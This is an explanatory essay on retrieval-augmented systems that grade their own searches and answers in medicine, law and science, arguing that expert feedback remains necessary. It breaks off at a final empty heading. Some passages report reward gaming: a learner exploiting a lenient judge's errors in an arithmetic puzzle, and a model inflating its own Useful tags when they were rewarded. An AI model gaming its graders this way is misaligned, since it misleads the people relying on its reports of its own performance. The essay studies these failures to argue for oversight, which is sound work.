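# Reliability of Self-Evaluating Retrieval Systems in Medicine, Law and Scientific Research

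## Self-evaluating retrieval systems and the argument for them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents for a question, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) uses them to answer it. A self-evaluating retrieval system is a RAG system that also grades its own searches, evidence or answers and acts on the grades, for instance by searching again when the evidence seems insufficient. Some researchers hope such systems can work in fields like medicine, law and science, where qualified people are too few and too expensive to check everything a machine writes.

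Mistakes in these fields can also have serious consequences. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing authority or out-of-date citation can make a plausible answer unusable. It therefore helps to separate three claims: that fetched documents improve a model's answers, that a system can grade its own work, and that the system is safe to run without expert review. Hospitals and law firms care about the third claim, and a person could accept the first two and still reject it.

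### From a question to a cited answer

A basic RAG system indexes its documents before anyone asks a question. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the system stores these lists in an index. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An older method scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, and some systems combine the two. The RAG system then gives the question and the passages to a language model, which draws on some passages, ignores others, and writes an answer with references.

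Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, built a conventional system of this kind that searched 23.9 million articles from the medical database PubMed, along with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. It gave the model 16 passages per question.

Each step can fail separately. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a painkiller suits a pregnant patient with kidney disease. If the search returns good passages about pregnancy but none about kidneys, the evidence is insufficient, meaning that the passages together do not contain what a correct answer needs. The model may then state a dose and cite a passage that gives that dose for pregnant patients. That claim is supported, because the cited passage states or implies it. The answer is still incomplete, because it doesn't account for the kidney disease, which is essential to the question.

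Models also hallucinate, a term that covers both making false statements and citing documents that do not exist or do not support the claim. Either fault can occur without the other. A model generates its references in much the same way as the rest of its text, so it can give an invented source for a true statement.

One search is often not enough. A lawyer who finds a statute then needs the cases that interpret it, and then needs to check whether those cases are still good law. Each query depends on the results of the one before, so newer systems search in rounds. Drozdov and colleagues gave each model they tested a web search, a search of court opinions, tools for reading what it found, and up to three hours per question. The models used between about 12 and about 100 turns.

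A system that searches in rounds has to decide when to stop. *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible errors. The system may stop before it has found enough information, or it may continue until irrelevant text builds up and misleads the model. A developer can fix the number of rounds in advance, but some questions need one search and others need five.

Self-grading is meant to settle this case by case. *Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that answers a question and gives its reasons, which a smaller model then compares with the fetched passages. If the passages support at least 70% of the reasons, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the unsupported reasons to the query and searches again. The "self" in self-evaluating refers to the whole system, so different models may write and grade the answer.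 Yang and colleagues separated these roles because they doubt that a model can criticise its own answers well.

A self-evaluating system is autonomous if it acts on its own grades and no expert reviews each answer before somebody uses it. A law firm could run the same software without making it autonomous, using the grades to help decide which memos a partner should read first.

### What experts do for these systems, and what it costs

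Expert feedback means judgments by qualified people, and it has three uses. Developers use it to train a system. For example, Kim and colleagues trained a filter on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that their annotators had marked as relevant or irrelevant. Developers also use it to test a system, which requires questions with answers that experts have agreed on. Finally, experts correct a system in use, as when a doctor rejects a suggested diagnosis.

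Human feedback for training and testing takes a large amount of expert time once, and other people can reuse the result. Correction in use takes additional time for every answer, for as long as the system runs. When somebody says that a method removes the need for human feedback, they could mean any of these three uses, so it helps to ask which.

Even creating a test set once takes a lot of expert time. Drozdov and colleagues assembled 413 test questions from 15 practising US attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience. For each question, the attorneys wrote a reference answer, a list of authorities and a marking scheme, and at least one more attorney reviewed the result. Each question took about four attorney-hours, so the full set took about 1,650 hours, or most of a working year for one lawyer, before any system was tested.

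Thirteen models answered every question, producing 5,369 answers to mark, each against about nine criteria. Drozdov and colleagues used a judge model for the marking, which is a language model that grades its own answers or another model's. Three attorneys had first compared candidate judges' marks with their own on 45 answers. The test leaves out legal work with no single right answer, such as strategy, negotiation and advice to clients, and feedback on that work would presumably cost even more.

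In medicine, Kim and colleagues needed 80,482 judgments to study 200 questions. The questions had 1,924 essential facts between them, and the search returned 16 passages for each question. Annotators compared every passage with every fact belonging to its question, which took 30,784 judgments before anyone had looked at an answer. Matching the models' references to the passages took another 26,032, and marking the answers for errors and omissions took the remaining 23,666.

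The 18 "medical experts" were nine medical students and nine residents or fellows (doctors still in specialist training). This was a reasonable choice for questions of general medicine, though it may also reflect how little time senior doctors have for such work. When a second annotator re-marked a sample of the models' statements as factual or not, agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A careful researcher would therefore want more than one expert per item, which raises the cost further.

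A programmer can run code and see whether it passes the tests, but in medicine and law the outcome that would show whether an answer was right tends to arrive late or not at all. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or seek treatment at another hospital. A badly drafted clause does no visible harm until there is a dispute, and most disputes that settle leave no ruling on who was right. These points rest more on common observation than on measurement. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a report on building a medical model, makes the related point that healthcare offers less material to learn from than coding or mathematics, and that many of its outcomes "cannot be graded by a simple executor or answer key".

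### The argument in five premises

If expert judgment is this scarce, a machine that can check itself looks very attractive. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Experts cannot check every answer.
2. Retrieved sources provide a check that needs no expert.
3. A model can apply that check to its own work.
4. Doing so makes its answers reliable enough for the field.
5. The errors that remain are fairly spread, and someone answers for them.

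Therefore such systems can run with little expert feedback.

Several research groups make parts of this argument, usually in support of narrower conclusions. In *SimRAG*, Xu, Liu and colleagues address the shortage of labelled data in medicine and science by having a model write its own practice material. The model reads an unlabelled medical text, picks out a phrase that could serve as an answer, and writes a question to fit it. The pair is kept only if a search with that question retrieves a document containing the answer. They describe the result as adapting a general model to a specialised field "using only unlabeled corpora".

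Yang and colleagues aim to reduce a different expense, human annotation. Earlier work trained systems to search in rounds on documents that people had marked as the right evidence for each question. Yang and colleagues instead train their system on questions with known answers, and it learns from its own successes and failures when to stop searching. They credit the method with "eliminating the need for costly human-annotated" data about the intermediate steps.

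*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the idea behind premises 2 and 3. It relies on what it calls the generator-verifier gap, the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, for example, a model might have to combine some of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 to reach 19. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes a little searching, but checking it takes a moment. If the same holds elsewhere, a model could mark work that it struggles to produce, and train itself on the marks. The paper sees the most promise in specialised domains "where labeled examples are scarce but verification criteria exist". In a RAG system, the retrieved sources are supposed to supply those criteria, and the question behind premise 2 is whether they do.

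Premise 4 also has supporters. Ryan and colleagues conclude from 1,000 multiple-choice or yes/no medical questions that their grading loop "enhances the clinical reliability" of such systems, but exam results are weak evidence of reliability in a clinic. The grounds for premise 5 lie outside computer science. Few people would call a system fit to run alone if, despite being right on average, it could repeatedly fail one group of patients or leave an injured client with nobody to hold responsible.

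Other researchers have gone further in removing people from training. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model invent questions with the help of a search engine while another copy learned to answer them. No person wrote a training question or answer. On seven sets of general-knowledge questions, the smaller version averaged 0.326, against 0.327 for a comparable system trained on human-made data. The larger version averaged 0.372, against 0.384. *Search Self-play* (2025) reports improvement "without requiring any external human supervision", and in *Dr. Free* (2026), too, every question and answer that the learner sees comes from the model itself. These results show that training can sometimes be done without expert feedback. But Yue and colleagues limit their claim to short answers that can be checked, and add that some of the invented answers will be wrong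 or ambiguous.

### What the label-free methods still take from people

All of these methods still need some human judgment. Yang and colleagues need a known correct answer for every practice question. Such answers are plentiful for the trivia questions they used, but in medicine or law, producing one is what takes four attorney-hours.

Xu and colleagues first train their model on general question sets made by people, then have it write its own questions, and score it on eleven more test sets with known answers. On seven medical test sets, the smaller of their two models rose from an average of 58.3 to 64.3 after training on the human-made data, and the self-made questions then added 1.7 points. For the larger model, the two stages contributed about equally. Yue and colleagues use no human questions in training, but they needed seven test sets with agreed answers to know that their system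 matched its rival.

Chen and colleagues automate most of the work of improving their medical model, but a person approves the plan before each round of training and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. In one round, the model's overall score on conversations with clinicians rose from 0.50 to 0.60. The team still rejected that version because it had become much worse on a subset of the cases. A rule that kept any version with a higher overall score would have accepted it.

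Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and current models would score higher. This changes little here, because even if a stronger model learns more from each label, someone still has to check whether it does.

### Whether scarcity makes experts dispensable

Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025) take the opposing view in *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*. They study professional search, such as the searches biomedical researchers do for work, and worry that the promise of automation reduces direct expert oversight and excludes users from a process they need to control. According to them, specialists want to see and change the query and trace each statement to its source, as well as judge the final answer.

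They also tested the alternative, in which models drafted answers to expert-written biomedical questions, criticised the drafts, and revised them. The model's own critique took the place of an expert's, and the revision prompt labelled it "Expert Feedback". Preliminary results were mixed, with no clear gain over leaving the critique out. They warn against using these systems to inform clinical decisions "without thorough expert oversight" because the remaining errors are subtle and are hardest to catch on exactly the questions that call for an expert.

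Taken literally, premise 1 is true, because no one could find enough lawyers to read every answer that a popular legal tool produces. But it rules out only the policy of reviewing everything. Experts could still check a random sample of answers, or every answer above some level of risk, much as tax inspectors choose which returns to audit because they cannot audit them all. They could also approve the system for certain kinds of question and forbid its use for the rest.

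The scarcity of expert time is also a reason to use it carefully, and a small amount can help with many questions. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on expert annotations for 200 questions, then used it unchanged with nine different models on more than 5,600 other questions and patient cases. On a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the filter scored 0.62 at picking out useful passages, compared with 0.52 for the same small model without the expert labels and 0.44 for GPT-4o, a much larger model. A score of 0.62 is not high, and a current model might do better unaided, but in this test a modest amount of expert feedback produced an improvement that a larger model alone did not. Kim and colleagues want automated methods to extend this kind of work, provided that researchers validate those methods against clinical experts.

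Defenders of the argument have a better reply than cost, which is that many people have no doctor or lawyer within reach. These people must choose between an unchecked answer and no answer, and it seems perverse to withhold help because the ideal kind is unavailable. This reply deserves weight, and it means that the system has to leave people better off than they would otherwise be, which is a lower standard than matching a specialist. But a confident wrong answer can be worse than none if it keeps someone away from a hospital or makes them miss a filing deadline, and qualified people have to check a good number of answers to learn how often that happens. So the lack of access may excuse a system from expert correction in use, but experts still need to test whether it meets the lower standard.

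The shortage of experts weakens the argument most when the system has to be tested. The fewer experts a field can spare, the more appealing a self-grading system becomes, and the harder it is to establish that its grades are reliable. Simonds and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem when they tried four different instructions for the judge in their arithmetic puzzle. With three of them, the model found wrong answers during training that the judge would accept, so its self-awarded marks increasingly diverged from its real performance. They noticed because an ordinary computer program can check arithmetic exactly. No such program exists for a differential diagnosis or a memo on conflicting precedents, so the divergence would have gone unnoticed until an expert checked the answers.

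## How a system grades its own searches and answers

A new question has no marking scheme, so a self-evaluating system needs another source of grades. Most systems use a language model that has learned to grade from examples. The third premise of the argument, that a model can check its own work, therefore depends on what the grader learned and who supplied the examples. Each system below removes some human input but still relies on some that is easy to miss.

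### Self-RAG

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added tokens that stand for grades. Their model writes an answer one sentence at a time and generates grades along the way, just as it generates words. Researchers still compare new systems with this one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it alongside newer designs. It has four types of grade:

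- A retrieval token decides whether to search before the next sentence. Its values are yes, no and continue, which means that the model goes on using the passages it already has.
- A relevance token marks a passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question.
- A support token marks a sentence as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by its passage.
- A usefulness token rates the answer from 1 to 5.

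Asai and colleagues define a useful answer as a helpful and informative one, "independently from whether it is in fact factual or not", so a false answer can receive a usefulness score of 5. The relevance and support tokens each concern a single passage. No token indicates whether the passages together are sufficient, or whether a passage is correct.

Before each sentence, the model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the retrieval token. It searches if "yes" has more than a set share of the total. Asai and colleagues set that share at 0.2 for most tasks, so the system searched readily. The model then takes each passage separately, drafts a sentence from it, and grades both. The system gives every draft a score:

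score = P + (w₁ × relevance) + (w₂ × support) + (w₃ × usefulness)

Here P is the probability of the sentence, and the weights, which default to 1, 1 and 0.5, set how much each grade counts. The system keeps the two best drafts, continues from both, and at the end returns the sequence with the best score.

Each grade in the formula is a number calculated from the probabilities of the token's possible values. Relevance is the probability of "relevant". Support is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported". For usefulness, the ratings from 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the grade is their average, weighted by probability.

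Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen for a headache. Passage A discusses the two drugs together, and the model drafts "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin." Passage B discusses headaches, and the model drafts "Ibuprofen works well for most headaches." With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| | Draft from passage A | Draft from passage B |
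|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence (P) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Relevance × 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Support × 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Usefulness × 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score | 2.40 | 2.10 |

Draft A's support grade could come from a 70% probability of full support and a 20% probability of partial support, since 0.70 + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80. Draft B is the more probable sentence and is better supported by its passage, but it ranks below draft A because that passage has little to do with the question.

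Because the grades are added together, a high one can make up for a low one. Suppose the model also drafts "Patients on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen for three days", with a relevant passage that does not support it. With 0.75 for probability, 0.95 for relevance, 0 for support and 0.45 for usefulness, the sentence scores 2.15 and beats draft B. Asai and colleagues offer a stricter setting that discards any sentence the model marks as unsupported. A developer can also raise the weight on support, which in their tests made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

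### Where Self-RAG's grades came from

Asai and colleagues used GPT-4, a much larger model, to grade the passages and sentences that Self-RAG learned from, because they considered human grading too expensive. They gave GPT-4 written instructions and a few worked examples for each type of token, and collected about 4,000 to 19,000 grades per type.

They then trained a smaller model to reproduce these grades. On new examples, it matched GPT-4 about 94% of the time for retrieval and for support, 80% for relevance and 74% for usefulness. It added grades to about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and responses. The final model learned from these to write answers and grades together, so its grades imitate those of the smaller model, which was itself trained to imitate GPT-4.

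Asai and colleagues checked only 20 of GPT-4's grades of each type against their own. They agreed on 95% for retrieval and relevance, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness. The figure for support, 18 agreements out of 20, is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 70% and 99%. The questions were general, so the researchers could reasonably judge them, but a law firm that trained the same design on case law would be relying on GPT-4's grading of what a court judgment supports.

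Self-RAG uses a stronger model instead of people to grade each passage and sentence. It keeps the existing questions and answers, many of which people wrote.

The grades changed how Self-RAG wrote. On a test of long answers with citations, its smaller version scored 66.9 for citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages support the claims. The same base model, trained on the same examples without passages or grades, scored 5.0 with ordinary retrieval.

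Later comparisons have been less favourable. Yang and colleagues report that a version rebuilt on a newer base model exactly matched the right answer on 38.2% of TriviaQA questions, against 58.9% for plain RAG with the same model and search program. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because exact matching marks an answer wrong if it puts the right name inside a sentence, whereas Asai and colleagues counted such answers as correct.

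### Corrective retrieval

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the search, with a method called CRAG that grades the retrieved passages before any model writes an answer. The grader is a separate model, about a ninth the size of the one trained to reproduce GPT-4's grades for Self-RAG. It scores each passage individually for relevance to the question.

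*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and the two thresholds for a trivia set called PopQA, which are 0.59 and −0.99. The scores lead to one of three actions:

- If at least one passage scores above 0.59, CRAG labels the search "correct". It splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, grades each strip, drops the irrelevant ones and gives the rest to the writing model.
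- If every passage scores below −0.99, the label is "incorrect". CRAG discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into keywords, and searches the web.
- In all other cases the label is "ambiguous", and CRAG combines the filtered passages with web results.

If three passages score 0.70, −0.20 and −0.995, the search counts as correct because of the first. If the best score were −0.90, the system would keep what it could from the passages and add web results, because it discards all the passages only when the grader scores every one as almost certainly irrelevant. In early tests without the "ambiguous" label, CRAG's performance depended more on the grader's accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a simpler rule, in which the system searches the web whenever no passage counts as correct. Two products described as using corrective retrieval could therefore treat the same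 doubtful evidence differently.

The label "correct" can mislead, since it means only that the search found something relevant. The grader never receives the answer, so CRAG can't detect when the answer misrepresents a good passage. Its fallback to web search also suits some fields better than others. Yan and colleagues prefer pages from authoritative sites, such as Wikipedia, but a hospital with a carefully chosen medical library might want the system to decline the question instead.

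The researchers trained this grader without having people judge whether passages were relevant. PopQA records the title of the Wikipedia page about each question's subject, and the researchers used that title to find good examples. They picked bad examples at random from the other search results for the same question. They acknowledge that a good example chosen this way is not always fully relevant. For instance, if a question asked about the dose of warfarin, a passage on the drug's history would come from the right page but wouldn't help answer the question.

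CRAG therefore doesn't need human relevance judgments, but it still needs a dataset that records where the answer is. For trivia, that record was a by-product of how the questions were made. The closest legal equivalent is the list of authorities that attorneys had to write for each question in *Legal Research Bench*.

### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Retrieved passages can be relevant but insufficient to answer a question, and Yang and colleagues built SIM-RAG to address this. After each search, the writing model drafts an answer with its reasoning. A separate model, the critic, reads the question, the draft, the reasoning and everything found so far, and either accepts or rejects the draft. If the critic rejects it, the writing model produces a new query, the system adds the results to the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit.

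The critic learns from the system's own practice runs, and one question with a known answer yields several labelled examples. Suppose the question is where a certain film's director was born, and the known answer is Belgium. After one search, the system has found the director's name and guesses France, so the run goes into the training data labelled "reject". After another search, it has the director's biography and answers Belgium, so this longer run is labelled "accept".

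This labelling counts a draft as acceptable if it matches the known answer, even if the model guessed the answer or remembered it from its original training. The critic therefore learns to predict whether an answer is right, which is related to, but different from, whether the evidence is sufficient. The difference hardly matters in trivia, but it matters in a legal brief, where a judge will want the authority as well as the conclusion.

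Some results support the idea that checking is easier than answering. Even with training, the small critic model could answer only 14.7% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require several documents, but it could still improve the answers of GPT-4, a far stronger model. When GPT-4 graded its own drafts instead, it did about as well on simple trivia but clearly worse on questions that needed several documents.

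The same experiments show the most that grading can achieve. On 500 HotpotQA questions, a model answering from memory got 20% exactly right, and SIM-RAG got about 30% with up to six rounds. When Yang and colleagues replaced the critic with one that had the answer key, the score rose to only 47%. On the other questions, the system never produced an exact match for the critic to accept, because the search or the writing model failed.

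SIM-RAG does not need people to judge the intermediate steps, but it still needs a known answer for every practice question. It may also need new practice runs whenever a developer replaces the writing model or the search program, because the critic has learned the mistakes of one particular system. The developer can reuse the known answers, but some will be out of date in fields where the law or treatment guidelines change.

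### Naming the error

A rejection indicates that something is wrong, but not what to change. Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Critic*, trained a grader that also classifies the error, using seven broad categories, 19 narrower ones and more than 4,000 specific ones. Three of the broad categories cover retrieved information that is incomplete, irrelevant or erroneous. The other four cover answers that are incomplete, inaccurate, off-topic or too long.

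The researchers built these categories mostly with models. Fifteen models answered questions from nine existing datasets. A larger model picked out the wrong answers, explained what was wrong with each, and attached more than 20,000 labels of its own choosing. After the researchers removed rare and badly formed labels, a clustering program sorted the remaining 4,000 or so into 20 groups, and GPT-4o named each group. Three human annotators then revised the groups and sorted them into the seven broad categories.

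When the grader finds an error, another model writes a short repair program from five actions: search again, rewrite the question, split it into smaller questions, explain or summarise a document, and write a new answer. In one example, the system was asked which mode short-wave broadcasters use and answered "Amplitude Modulation". The grader marked the answer as off-topic and the information as incomplete. The repair program clarified the question, summarised the passages with that question in mind, and wrote a new answer, "Olivia and MFSK", which are two digital radio modes.

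This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score across seven datasets from 28.7 with plain retrieval to 34.0. Self-RAG scored 24.7 with the same base model. Dong and colleagues counted the errors of two models and attributed 41% of them to the search and 59% to the writing. A system that grades only its passages, as CRAG does, would not address the writing errors.

RAG-Critic does not need people to label individual errors, but it still depends on known answers from nine datasets, annotators who organised the error categories, and people who edited a table that matches errors with repairs. All nine datasets cover general knowledge. The 19 mid-level categories include factual inaccuracy and confusion between similar names, but none is specifically for precedents that a later court has overruled, so a law firm would need lawyers to add that category.

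### Grading without an outside model

Unlike Self-RAG and RAG-Critic, the model in *Reflective RAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not learn from a stronger model. It tags each passage it retrieves as Useful, Redundant or Confusing before it continues. If the latest tag is Confusing and the model tries to answer, the system blocks the answer and makes the model search or reason further.

One test question was about the release year of the sequel to a film with a character called Johnny 5. The search returned a passage about the Johnny English films, and the model tagged the passage as Confusing. The model then tried to answer "1986", the year of the original film. The system blocked this answer and made the model search again. This time the model found the sequel, *Short Circuit 2*, and answered "1988".

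Wu and colleagues tagged training passages by how much each one helped the model towards the known answer. They took the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer with the passage, and subtracted the logarithm of the probability without it. If a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.02 to 0.60, the difference is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.4. If it lowers the probability from 0.02 to 0.01, the difference is about −0.7. They tagged passages with large positive values Useful, those with large negative values Confusing, and those near zero Redundant.

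This removes both the human graders and the outside model, but the calculation requires the correct answer. Wu and colleagues used questions from three public datasets that already had answers, and they kept only practice runs that ended with the right one. They call the system "fully self-contained", which is a fair description of the grader, but the correct answers came from outside the system.

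After this stage, the team trained the model further by trial and error, with a reward of up to 0.8 for a correct answer, judged against an answer key, and 0.2 for the right format. They did not reward the tags because, in earlier attempts, doing so had led the model to inflate its grades by tagging too much as Useful and avoiding the other two tags.

It is also unclear how much the tags contribute. Blocking answers after a Confusing tag raised the share of exact answers from 35.6% to 37.7% on one dataset and from 26.7% to 30.3% on another. When the system always made an extra search, whatever the tag, it scored 37.3% and 31.3%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from searching again, and the tags may mainly prevent unnecessary searches.

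### When the grades change the model

In the systems described so far, a wrong grade given during use spoils one answer. Developers can also use a model's own grades to train it, in which case a wrong grade changes the model and may affect every later answer.

SimRAG, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps a practice question written by the model only if a search with that question retrieves a document containing the intended answer. No judge model scores the questions, so the model in training cannot exploit a judge's mistakes. But the check doesn't establish that the answer is correct. If an old textbook recommends a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, a question about that recommendation can pass. SimRAG doesn't need specialists to write questions and answers, but it still relies on human-made general questions in the first stage of training and on texts written by experts, whose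 accuracy it doesn't check.

Self-reward training, as Simonds and colleagues practise it, goes further and uses no reference answers. The learner writes several solutions to each problem, and a judge model, usually a fixed copy of the learner from before training, marks each one correct or incorrect. Training then makes the solutions marked correct more probable. The judge receives only the problem and the final solution, so the learner's commentary can't affect the mark.

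On one set of calculus problems, the learner improved even though the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at rates of roughly 10% each. Another learner practised on problems it had written itself, with its original version as the judge. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of a university integration contest, an 8% improvement, though the exam has only 20 problems. A weaker judge could also help a stronger learner. One model rose from 50% to 67% on the exam with GPT-4o as the judge, although GPT-4o itself scored 42%.

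These results suggest that training can still work when the judge makes occasional mistakes. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the learner can find them and repeat whatever scores well, as happened with the arithmetic puzzle. The method still needed human work, since the researchers had to refine the judge's instructions until the learner could no longer exploit them. It also involves no retrieval. A judge can check a calculus solution from the solution alone, but checking a diagnosis requires facts about the patient and the disease that the judge must get from elsewhere.

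Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to supply those facts in *RSIMed*. They train models to diagnose rare diseases from the records of one American medical centre. For these cases, the reference answer is the diagnosis the centre recorded. Such cases are few, so the system also writes new practice questions, and a model has to write the reference answers to those too.

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training starts from a patient's case without the recorded diagnosis. It searches a collection of 57 million medical passages and question-answer pairs and writes a question and a reference answer from what it finds. Another copy, the validator, searches again and rejects the question if it is incoherent or if the new passages contradict the answer. The validator accepts the question if the evidence is inconclusive. Dai and colleagues chose this rule to keep the questions varied, even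 at the risk of wrong answers.

The learner then answers each question eight times without the passages, and a judge model scores every attempt. Up to 0.40 of the reward is for how well the answer and its reasoning compare with the reference, 0.20 is for an exact match, and 0.20 is for using the required format. The last 0.20 depends on whether the answer names the same disease, whether it is equally specific, and how similar the wording is. Training favours attempts that score above the average of the eight. If all eight earn the same reward, the learner gains nothing from them, so the system aims for questions that the learner gets right about half the time.

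All of this measures agreement with the reference answer, so a correct diagnosis loses marks if the reference is wrong. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.5-Chat access to medical databases and had it audit 200 of the questions that the validator had accepted. It rated 84.1% of them valid, which suggests that roughly one in six was faulty, though the auditor is itself a language model.

The method still worked well on its own test. The larger model's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 42.1% after a first stage of training on recorded diagnoses, then to 51.6% during a second stage of practice on both recorded cases and new questions. GPT-5.6, which was not trained for this task, scored 39.9% in its best setting. When the researchers used only recorded cases in the second stage, accuracy peaked at 46.3% and later fell to 13.3%, so the new questions helped.

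The recorded diagnoses also mattered a great deal. Practice on self-written questions added only 1.6 points without the first stage, while the second stage of the full method added 9.5 points. The 2,452 cases in the final test also depended on diagnoses recorded by the hospital.

RSIMed relies on judgments that doctors already made while treating patients, and on the literature behind the reference answers, so no specialist has to write or check each new practice question. This is a sensible way to reuse expert work, but it helps less in fields that keep no comparable records. In legal advice, for example, a client's file may show what the lawyer recommended but not whether the advice was right.

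The table compares the systems. The "standard" column gives what each grader uses when it makes its judgment.

| System | Object of the grade | Grader | Standard | Use of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, Asai and colleagues | The need to search, each passage, each sentence and the answer | The writing model, after learning from GPT-4's grades | The question and one passage at a time | Searches if needed and keeps the drafts with the best scores |
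| CRAG, Yan and colleagues | Each passage | A small separate model | Relevance to the question | Filters the passages, replaces them with web results, or combines the two |
| SIM-RAG, Yang and colleagues | The draft answer and its reasons | A separate critic | The question and everything found so far | Returns the answer or searches again |
| RAG-Critic, Dong and colleagues | The draft answer and the passages | A separate critic | Error categories learned from other models' mistakes | Writes and runs a repair program |
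| Reflective RAG, Wu and colleagues | Each new passage | The writing model | How far the passage is likely to help | Blocks an answer that follows a Confusing tag |
| SimRAG, Xu and colleagues | Self-written training questions | A search program | Whether a retrieved document contains the answer | Keeps or discards the question |
| Self-reward training, Simonds and colleagues | Practice solutions | A fixed copy of the model, or another model | The problem alone | Makes solutions with good marks more probable |
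| RSIMed's validator, Dai and colleagues | Self-written questions and reference answers | A frozen copy of the model | Newly retrieved passages | Rejects questions that are incoherent or contradicted |
| RSIMed's judge, Dai and colleagues | Practice answers | A frozen copy of the model | A recorded diagnosis, or a reference answer that a model wrote | Makes better answers more probable |

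## Why an answer supported by its source can still be wrong

The argument's second premise, that retrieved sources provide a check that needs no expert, is partly true. When a system cites a passage for the claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, a judge model can check whether the passage makes that claim. But this check doesn't establish that the drug is safe for a particular patient in her pregnancy.

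### Five properties that can come apart

In the earlier example of the pregnant patient with kidney disease, a passage supported the dose, but the retrieved passages were not sufficient and the answer was not complete. Relevance and correctness also matter. A passage is relevant if it contains information that helps answer the question, and a claim is correct if it is true for the case and date in question.

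Kim and colleagues used a stricter definition of relevance, in which a passage was relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one fact that a good answer must contain. Full support meant that a reader could infer the fact directly from the passage, and partial support meant that the reader also needed assumptions or outside knowledge. Annotators marked a passage as irrelevant if it was on the right topic but supported none of these facts. This definition works well in a study, but applying it requires the right answer, and a system in use has to estimate relevance without one.

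Judging whether passages are sufficient raises the same difficulty. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they yield some plausible answer to the question, so the judgment needs no answer key. In one of its examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence that says Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient. When a 2024 model applied this definition to 115 examples, its judgments matched human labels 93% of the time.

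However, the definition deliberately allows the plausible answer to be false. If Ali has since moved to Canada, the old passages still meet the definition. A grader can therefore measure only something weaker than true sufficiency, which requires the passages to contain the information in a correct answer.

In one case from the medical study, GPT-4o with retrieval was asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. It answered 400 mg. The research behind this answer used 400 mg as a standard adult dose but did not examine whether it was the safest, so the source was relevant but did not support the claim.

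A claim can also be supported by a passage that is irrelevant to the question. When the question was whether poison ivy spreads from person to person, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. The smaller model described the fictional character. A grader that compared each sentence with its passage might have accepted this answer, even though it didn't address the question.

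In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. With retrieval, it classified the level as abnormal because a retrieved source listed an upper limit of 25 ng/mL. The source supported this answer, but the answer was incorrect because the source's range did not fit the context of the question.

Correct claims can also come with poor evidence, so a correct answer is a weak sign that the search worked. In the same study, about 95% of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages were still correct. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient, presumably from memory or by guessing well.

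A supported answer can also be incomplete. Patients who ask how long this year's flu usually lasts want to know how long they will be ill, but after retrieval, the models in the medical study described the length of flu seasons instead. Every sentence of such an answer could be correct without telling patients what they asked. Models also left out essential facts that the search had found, which can happen even when the passages contain enough information to answer the question. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tests memory systems for AI agents, points out that an answer can have evidence for everything it contains and still omit items that the question asked for.

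A system can score higher on support by leaving things out, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems write research reports on Chinese law. They scored each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. They multiplied the three scores, so a citation with a zero on any of them got zero overall. Self-RAG instead adds its grades, which lets a high one make up for a zero. Farui, a legal product, had the most trustworthy citations, averaging 0.91 out of 1, but it scored only 0.40 for covering the required issues, while the other six systems scored at least 0.84.

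### Legal warrant

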